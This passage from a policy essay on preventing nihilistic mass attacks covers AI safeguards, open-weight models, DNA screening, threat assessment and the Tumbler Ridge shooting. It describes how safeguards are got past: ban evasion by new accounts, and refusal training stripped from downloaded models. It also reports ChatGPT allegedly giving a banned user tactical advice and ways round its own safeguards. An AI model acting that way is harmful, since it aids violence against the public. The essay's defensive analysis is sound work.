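A weapons project would require many answers, which helps the defender. Suppose a person needs 20 answers that the classifier is supposed to block, and the classifier misses 5% of his attempts. He would need about 400 attempts on average, and the developer would see about 380 blocked attempts. Most impulsive people would give up long before that. The example is too optimistic about patient people, because somebody who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly until the developer discovers and fixes it.

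Few nihilistic attackers would encounter such a classifier, since nearly all of them want guns, knives or bombs. If one did ask about a pathogen out of curiosity and the chatbot refused, he might turn to an easier weapon. Binder advises leaving plotters to struggle with weapons they will never complete, which suggests that refusing could sometimes lead to more deaths. But a shooting kills far fewer people than an epidemic could, so the classifier would still do more good than harm if it prevented even a few capable people from starting an epidemic.

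### Bans and identity checks

Developers also review how people use their models. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, employees look at some of them, and the company may close an account or, in serious cases, tell the police.

A ban does little if the user can open another account. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker before the shooting, but she created a second account, according to Security Management. This took no technical skill. Suspensions didn't stop the investigators in the GAO test either.

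Identity checks can help a company enforce bans. The user typically photographs an official document and their own face, and the company or a contractor checks that the two match. The company can then recognise a banned user who returns. It can also reserve certain abilities for adults, which would exclude many of the known attackers.

Identity checks are a weak way to predict who is dangerous, because a document doesn't show what its holder wants. Most teenagers who later attack a school have no criminal record that a check would reveal. The risk of being traced also does little to deter someone who expects to die. Against nihilists, the checks help mainly by adding practical obstacles. They take time, so an impulsive person may not bother, and a banned person needs somebody else's documents to return.

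A patient adult with a clean record would pass access checks under his own name. But he would still have to avoid suspicion throughout the project, which is harder if every conversation is tied to his identity.

### Trusted access for scientists

Strict filters on biology inevitably block some vaccine researchers and doctors. The usual answer is trusted access, in which the developer gives the public a heavily filtered model and offers approved institutions one with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2. In a good scheme, the developer would confirm that the institution exists, ask what the work is for, give each scientist a personal account and keep records of its use.

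A loner without an institution can't get trusted access unless he steals an account or an approved user helps him. This makes it the most reliable of these barriers against the typical nihilistic attacker, provided the public version of the model is well protected.

Vetting offers much less protection against an insider. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the anthrax letters came from a respected scientist in a government laboratory, the kind of person a developer would approve. Righetti's estimates also suggest that biologists are far more likely than other people to attempt an attack with a virus. Vetting should therefore continue after approval. A developer could check whether a scientist's questions still fit the project the institution described, and a laboratory could require a second person to approve the most sensitive work.

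Access checks can also be unfair, because a large university can easily prove that its research is legitimate, while an independent scientist or a small laboratory in a poor country may struggle to. Developers could give these researchers supervised access through a recognised institution, but the researchers would then depend on the institution's goodwill.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all of these barriers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so they don't apply to an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. The developer's classifiers, for example, work only if the user chooses to run them.

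A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, at least at first. In the Tech Against Terrorism test, Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, was one of the two safest models, and China's MiniMax was close behind. But people can undo this training, often cheaply. The two altered models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Hadley knows of no developer that has convincingly shown how to make refusals permanent, and of no major open-weight release whose developer published the results of trying to remove the model's refusals.

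A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from a model's training text. The model still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training on such material, and it did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the model was fairly small, and filtering may be harder for a large one, which can infer more. Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate biologists need.

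The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began offering Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights later that month. British and American government testers had compared it with closed models on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Other well-known open-weight families include Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM, Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models.

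That lag limits how long safeguards on closed models can protect anyone. Claude Opus 4 led Anthropic to tighten its biological safeguards in May 2025. Anyone can now download models that are probably more capable overall, although they may know less about biology. If Claude Opus 4 was dangerous without those safeguards, some of that danger is already beyond any company's control.

Hadley argues that an open-weight model without safeguards is close to an ideal tool for terrorists because it is cheap, adaptable and private. This is persuasive for an organised group, but less so for a loner. The models that run on an ordinary home computer are much less capable than the best ones, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for home equipment. A loner could rent access from a company that hosts a model of that size, but the company could check its customers and close accounts.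 Hadley wants hosts to take on that duty, but fears that a company in a permissive country could offer an altered model to anyone with an account.

The attackers in the best-documented cases used popular chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. This is some evidence that impulsive people use whatever is familiar, but those chatbots often gave them what they asked for, so they had little reason to try others. If popular chatbots became stricter, a few attackers, most likely the patient ones, might look elsewhere.

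Hadley proposes that developers try to strip the safeguards from their own open-weight models before release and publish the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is very capable, they might limit or cancel the release. The test is much more useful before release than after, because a developer can't reverse a release. Hadley doesn't want to ban open-weight models, which let hospitals and governments keep sensitive data on their own machines and let countries without a leading AI company run capable systems under their own laws.

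### Screening orders for DNA

Some barriers would still work even if an attacker had an AI model with no safeguards. One of the most important for biology is screening by the companies that make synthetic DNA, the custom genetic material that laboratories order for research. The supplier compares the sequence a customer requests with sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, it asks who the customer is and why they want the sequence before deciding whether to fill the order.

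Screening orders for synthetic DNA would be a serious obstacle for a teenager working at home, who has no laboratory address or plausible reason for the order. It would be less of an obstacle for a scientist, who has both. It would make no difference to someone who didn't need synthetic DNA, such as the Southport attacker with his crude toxin.

Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but some suppliers don't, and those that do can miss things. Amodei, who supports mandatory screening, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled test orders containing genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. The material was not a working virus, and turning it into one would take skills like those that most beginners in the Active Site trial failed to master, but voluntary screening should still have stopped the orders. Suppliers do fix weaknesses when researchers report them. In 2025,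 researchers led by Microsoft found a gap in screening software and worked with suppliers to close most of it before publishing.

US law has been slow to require screening. A policy announced in 2024 would have required recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI plan that July again called for such a requirement, which would cover laboratories that take federal money but not private buyers. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, which would cover private buyers too.

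The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers to screen for dangerous sequences, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree before it can take effect. By early 2026, neither the United States nor the EU had a general law in force requiring every supplier to screen. A determined buyer can look for the least careful supplier, so a gap in one country weakens protection in others.

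Controls on chemicals are more established in Europe than in the United States. EU law restricts public sales of certain explosive ingredients and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. In the United States, Congress let the main federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants against terrorists expire in July 2023.

### What the safeguards cost

Filters mostly inconvenience people who mean no harm. When Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on ordinary use, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 more refusals in a million harmless conversations. If only one user in a million were dangerous, almost everyone the filter stopped would be innocent. Biologists would be stopped much more often than the average user.

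Classifiers also add to the computation needed to run a model, by 23.7% in the system Sharma and colleagues described. Amodei has since put the cost of Anthropic's classifiers at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Developers can evidently make classifiers cheaper, but a company that leaves them out still saves money, while the public bears the risk. This is a reason for governments to require classifiers from every company whose models are capable enough to pose that risk.

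Identity checks put private information at risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users from one of its contractors. Checks could also exclude people who have no documents or who need to stay anonymous, such as a teenager asking about abuse at home. According to a survey cited by IBTimes UK, 64% of American teenagers have used a chatbot and 28% use one every day, so requiring checks for all users would affect millions of children.

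For biological weapons, the benefits of safeguards could easily outweigh these drawbacks. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths rises by about 0.85 percentage points. That is at least 85 more expected deaths a year (0.0085 × 10,000), so safeguards that removed half of the increase would save more than 40 lives a year on average. The scenario assumes more help from AI than any trial has yet measured. But a severe epidemic could also kill millions of people, far more than the 10,000 used in this estimate.

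Equally strict filters for all violent subjects are harder to justify. They would affect far more people, including novelists, historians and victims of violence, and attackers can easily learn about guns and knives elsewhere. A chatbot can refuse a user who has said he wants to hurt someone without refusing everyone who asks about guns. For biological weapons, a developer has good reason to block the most dangerous instructions for every unvetted user, because a patient attacker is unlikely to reveal his purpose.

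## Can such people be noticed and stopped before they act?

An AI model's filter can block a dangerous answer even if nobody has identified the person asking as a threat. Stopping a shooting or a stabbing, however, usually depends on noticing the attacker in time, because he needs little that a filter could block.

### Why punishment deters so little

The threat of prison works best on people who expect to survive their crime. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught discourages crime much more than the length of the sentence. Neither is likely to deter mass shooters, who attack in front of witnesses, expect the police to come and often mean to die. A trial also gives more publicity to survivors who wanted to be known.

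Punishment can still influence the people around an attacker. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted both parents of a 15-year-old who had killed four students at his school, after prosecutors argued that they had given him access to a gun and ignored signs of distress. A parent who fears prison has a reason to lock a gun away, even if the child doesn't care about his own fate.

Police can also arrest someone for plotting an attack, which stops him whether or not he fears prison, but they have to find out about him first.

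### How often attackers tell somebody

Many attackers disclose their plans. In the FBI's study of 63 active shooters, 56% had leaked their intent to a third party. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had done so, compared with 51% of the adults. Jillian Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who had carried out mass public shootings in the United States since 1966 and found that 46.5% had leaked their plans. This figure may be lower partly because a remark to a friend was less likely to leave a record in the older cases.

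Teenagers planning an attack mostly tell other teenagers. The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning something, and that person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling. But in the FBI's study, people who noticed worrying behaviour most often raised it with the future shooter himself, and somebody told the police in only 41% of cases.

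All these rates describe people who attacked, and investigators searched their lives for warnings afterwards. The rates show that a warning often comes before an attack. They don't show how often a warning leads to one, and most teenagers who talk about shooting up their school never try.

There is little evidence that fame-seekers are the most likely to leak their plans, even though they want an audience. Peterson and colleagues found that leaking was associated with suicidal feelings and a history of counselling, and concluded that it was best understood as a cry for help. Lankford's studies can't settle the question because he identified fame-seekers by what they had said or written, so the ones he found would look talkative even if fame-seekers in general are not.

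An attacker who posts a manifesto minutes before he starts shooting still gets an audience, but the police have almost no time to stop him. Someone who wants the approval of a small online group has more reason to talk about his plans early, but the group's members are less likely than his classmates to report him.

Other attackers go quiet before they act. Meloy and Kupper's *Going Dark Redux* examines the man who killed five people at the Capital Gazette, a newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, in June 2018. He had resented the newspaper since 2011, when it reported his conviction for harassing a former schoolmate. He sued it for defamation and posted hundreds of hostile tweets, including 330 in 2014, but none was a direct enough threat to prosecute. In January 2016, after losing his final appeal, he stopped posting. He spent the next two and a half years preparing while the journalists assumed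 he had moved on.

The man began with a personal grievance, which Meloy and Kupper think eventually became a hatred of humanity. The case shows that silence after years of fixation is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Because they chose it for being extreme, it can't establish how common such silences are.

He went quiet in public but kept using the internet to prepare. Someone like him might now ask a chatbot his questions. As Mother Jones points out, such conversations can also be a form of leakage, but usually only the AI company can see them.

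### How threat assessment works

Schools and police use threat assessment to decide which warnings are serious. The method grew out of Secret Service research on people who had attacked or tried to attack public figures. Few of these people had threatened their targets directly, so assessors pay attention to what a person is doing as well as what he says. Someone who has never made a threat but is studying earlier attackers and trying to get a gun may be more dangerous than someone who shouts a threat in an argument.

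A school's team typically includes an administrator, a counsellor or psychologist, and a police officer. When someone reports a worrying remark, the team interviews the student and any witnesses. If he was joking or briefly angry, an apology may be enough. If he seems to mean it, the team warns possible victims, asks his parents about guns at home, arranges mental health care and keeps checking on him. The team doesn't have to predict whether he would have attacked, because most of these steps are worth taking for any student in that much trouble.

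Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2012) tested the approach by randomly assigning 40 Virginia schools either to adopt it or to wait. Among 201 students who made threats, those at schools that adopted it had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension. Avoiding long suspensions is a benefit because a suspended teenager may spend more time alone, with fewer adults watching him.

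The trial could not show whether threat assessment prevents mass killings, because they are so rare. The United States has more than 100,000 schools. Even if all 16 nihilistic incidents that ISD counted in 2025 had been at schools, the chance of one occurring at any of 40 typical schools in a year would be less than 1 in 150. The Secret Service has reviewed 67 school plots that were stopped between 2006 and 2018, often because other students spoke up. These cases are encouraging, although some of the plotters might have given up anyway.

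Many assessors evaluate adults who may attack alone with a checklist called TRAP-18, which Meloy developed and earns money from. In a German study of imprisoned jihadists, it correctly identified 80% of the violent ones and 93% of the nonviolent ones. Meloy and Kupper also report that researchers have found at least one of the checklist's eight immediate warning signs in each of more than 500 attackers. One of those signs is planning, preparing or carrying out an attack, which makes this finding less impressive.

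Assessors can also miss a threat by looking for an ideology. Between 2019 and 2021, the Southport attacker's schools referred him three times to Britain's Prevent programme, which closed his case each time. An official review published in 2025 found that staff had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. This mistake is especially dangerous with nihilistic attackers, because their lack of a cause is no evidence of how much they want to kill.

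### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five children and a staff member before killing herself, DW reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) puts the number of injured at about 25.

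Local services had known about her for years. According to Mother Jones, she had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment, and had dropped out of school. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Police also confiscated guns from the home at one point and later returned them, but the authorities say she used other guns in the attack.

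OpenAI had separate evidence, because she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged her account, and employees reviewed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police and that management decided against it. The company banned the account instead. After the attack, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to police.

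She was able to use ChatGPT after the ban because OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

The full conversations are still not public. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were parts of them, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the magazine's account, in which OpenAI reportedly closed the shooter's first account because she had asked about mass killings at a real shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT allegedly gave her tactical advice and suggested ways round its own safeguards. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article, and the police were still investigating.

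If that is accurate, it weakens OpenAI's defence, because a real place makes a scenario more worrying. Even so, plenty of people write violent fiction set in real places. The second account would be harder to excuse, because the chatbot would have been helping someone OpenAI had already banned over violent content.

Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about the fire and the guns, and they might have filed OpenAI's report without acting on it. But the call would have taken little effort, and it could have brought together what the company, the police and her doctors each knew, which is the purpose of threat assessment.

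Banning her without a referral was a poor choice because OpenAI lost track of her and nobody outside the company learned why it had closed the account. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the company seemed to be trying to limit its corporate risk.

### New rules, lawsuits and a bill

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI had said it might tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's letter describes looser criteria, under which a user need not mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to refer them. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The letter does not mention reviewing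 other accounts that OpenAI banned under the old rules, which would be an obvious way to look for similar cases.

Sam Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. That month victims' families filed seven lawsuits, according to The New York Times (2026), and survivors filed 30 more in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation.

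The province then sued as well. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. Although prison can't deter an attacker who expects to die, the prospect of paying damages gives AI companies a reason to report more threats, even without a verdict.

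Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). Companies that broke the rules could face administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater (DLA Piper, 2026). A new regulator could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*). That guidance may matter more than the penalties, because the employees who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account disagreed on that question.

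The bill is not yet law, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes to it. In late November the responsible minister defended the bill before a parliamentary committee and cited Tumbler Ridge.

Older reporting duties are poorly suited to nihilistic attackers. Since the 1976 Tarasoff ruling, California therapists have had a duty to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, and many other states have adopted similar rules. These rules usually apply only when there is an identifiable victim, and someone who hates everybody may never name one. US federal law lets online companies disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death, but it doesn't require them to. A duty designed for these attackers would have to depend on signs of preparation instead of a named target.

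### One billion users and 1,000 plotters

A company that searches its users' conversations for plotters faces the base-rate problem. When the base rate (how common something is in the whole population) is very low, even an accurate test mostly flags the wrong people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has one billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack. An automated detector catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then check each flag, keeping 90% of the true cases and clearing 99.9% of the false ones.

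| Stage | Plotters | Other people | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 990 | about 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Kept by the reviewers | 891 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The detector alone would be useless for deciding when to call the police, but after the review, nearly half the reports would be correct. The two stages together would miss 109 plotters.

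The result depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they cleared 99% of the false flags instead of 99.9%, about 10,000 innocent people would still be reported, and only 8% of the reports would be right. With the accuracy that TRAP-18 achieved in the German study, about 1% would be right, and assessors who use TRAP-18 normally know much more about a person than what they told a chatbot. At ten minutes a flag, reviewing a million flags would also take about 100 full-time reviewers a year.

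Repeated checks increase the number of people wrongly flagged. If the detector checked everyone once a month, with an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake each time, it would wrongly flag about 12 million people in a year.

Other evidence can help far more than a slightly better detector. Suppose schools and families had already reported 10,000 people as worrying, and 100 of them were plotters. The same detector, applied only to this group, would flag 99 of the plotters and about ten other people, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. This is a strong reason to link a company's warnings to local threat assessment teams, who may already know the person flagged.

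### The cost of a wrong report

In the invented example, about 1,000 innocent people would be reported to the police, along with 891 plotters. Many people would accept that if it prevented hundreds of murders. But the innocent people reported would disproportionately include novelists, people with violent intrusive thoughts, and unhappy teenagers who had said something terrible they didn't mean. An armed officer at the door could also make a suicidal person's crisis worse.

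Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that the police often fail to respond properly to reports. In January 2018, for example, a caller warned the FBI about a man who killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, about six weeks later, but the bureau never passed the warning to its Miami office. As reports multiply, so do false alarms, and an office with hundreds of weak reports to check is more likely to overlook a strong one.

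Heavy penalties for missing a threat could make companies report too much. An Epoch Times article on the Canadian bill objects that it combines unclear obligations with large fines. The objection is fair as far as incentives go, because a company that is fined for missing attackers but not for wrongful reports has reason to report people on weak evidence. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring companies to publish how many people they report and how many of the reports prove justified.

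Monitoring also has gaps. Businesses buy ChatGPT accounts for their staff on terms that largely keep OpenAI from seeing the conversations, and Mother Jones reports more than nine million such users. Developers cannot monitor conversations with a downloaded model. And if people believe that a chatbot reports them, some who might have been talked out of violence will stop confiding in it.

When the evidence is too weak to justify calling the police, a company can still change how its chatbot responds or have a trained person review more of the conversation. A company can justify these steps on much weaker evidence because they do much less harm to an innocent user than a police visit.

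### Withholding names

The No Notoriety campaign asks journalists not to publicise attackers' names and faces, on the theory that attackers are partly seeking fame. Meloy and Kupper follow it by leaving the Capital Gazette attacker's name out of their paper. Withholding names could plausibly deter attackers who want to be remembered, but no study has shown that it reduces mass killings, and researchers disagree about whether news coverage leads to further attacks in the short term.

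The best supporting evidence comes from research on suicide. In 1987 Austrian newspapers agreed to report suicides in the Vienna subway less sensationally. Gernot Sonneck and colleagues found that subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year, and stayed low. Choosing how to die differs from planning murder, but in both cases publicity can make a particular act seem like an option.

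Withholding names has less effect on the True Crime Community, whose members find and share attackers' names even when newspapers don't print them. It can also let rumours spread. After the Southport murders, the police could not at first name the 17-year-old suspect because of his age. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online and helped set off riots across England. Authorities can limit this risk by correcting false claims quickly and stating basic facts without making the attacker a celebrity.

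In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. Police should therefore give attackers' names to companies that may hold evidence, even if newspapers don't print them.

### Breaking up the audience

If some attackers kill for an online circle's approval, shutting that circle down should reduce their reward for killing. Research on other hostile communities partly supports this. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit's closure of two hateful forums in 2015. Many of the forums' users left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two banned Reddit communities to new websites. Both became less active, but the language in one, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, became more hostile.

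These studies measured what people wrote, and most of the users were not violent. Closing a forum may still be worthwhile, because a smaller successor reaches fewer curious teenagers, even if its members are more extreme. The 764 network survived its founder's arrest by splitting up, so platforms and police would have to act repeatedly.

Closing a forum can also destroy a source of warnings. The leader of Maniac Murder Cult went to prison because the recruit he was instructing worked undercover for the FBI. When members are discussing a specific attack, investigators may do better to watch for a while, provided they can step in quickly. Waiting is much harder to defend when members are coercing children, because the harm is already happening.

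### Helping someone in despair

Since so many mass shooters are suicidal, suicide prevention might stop some attacks. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 people who came to emergency departments in a suicidal crisis. Staff at some hospitals helped patients write a plan for coping with the next crisis and phoned them afterwards. Over six months, these patients showed 45% less suicidal behaviour than patients at hospitals that gave the usual care. The study was not randomised, and it did not measure violence towards others.

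There is also good evidence that teaching young people to manage their reactions can reduce ordinary violence. In randomised trials in Chicago, Sara Heller and colleagues (2017) tested a programme that taught teenage boys from poor neighbourhoods to slow down and reconsider in tense situations. Arrests for violent crime fell by 45% to 50% during the programme. But it might do little to stop a committed plotter, because an attack that takes months to plan is very different from a fight that starts in seconds.

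No trial has shown that crisis support prevents mass killings, and the killings are too rare for one to do so soon. Crisis support is worth providing even without that proof, because it helps many people who would never hurt anyone, and a suicidal teenager needs the same care whether or not he was going to attack.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. Almost none of them are dangerous to others, so a chatbot that treated despair as a sign of a future massacre would be wrong nearly every time and would drive away people who needed help.

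A better answer takes the despair seriously. The chatbot can ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, since research gives no sign that asking makes suicide more likely. It can help them reach a friend, relative or crisis line, and O'Leary has promised that ChatGPT will direct more users to local services. If the person also talks about killing others, the chatbot should refuse any help with an attack and not agree that people are worthless. But it should usually keep talking, because a flat refusal may end the only conversation the person is having.

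The evidence that chatbots can do this well is limited but promising. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than in the group waiting for treatment. The researchers built the chatbot for therapy and supervised its use, so the result may not carry over to a general chatbot that tends to agree with its users. Nobody has tested whether either kind can dissuade someone from murder.

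People in despair may also want to know who will see what they write. In its August 2025 policy, OpenAI said it did not report self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might report an imminent threat to somebody else. That rule is reasonable for most users, who are a danger to no one or only to themselves. It is hardest to apply to someone who wants to die and to kill others, because his first messages may mention only the wish to die.
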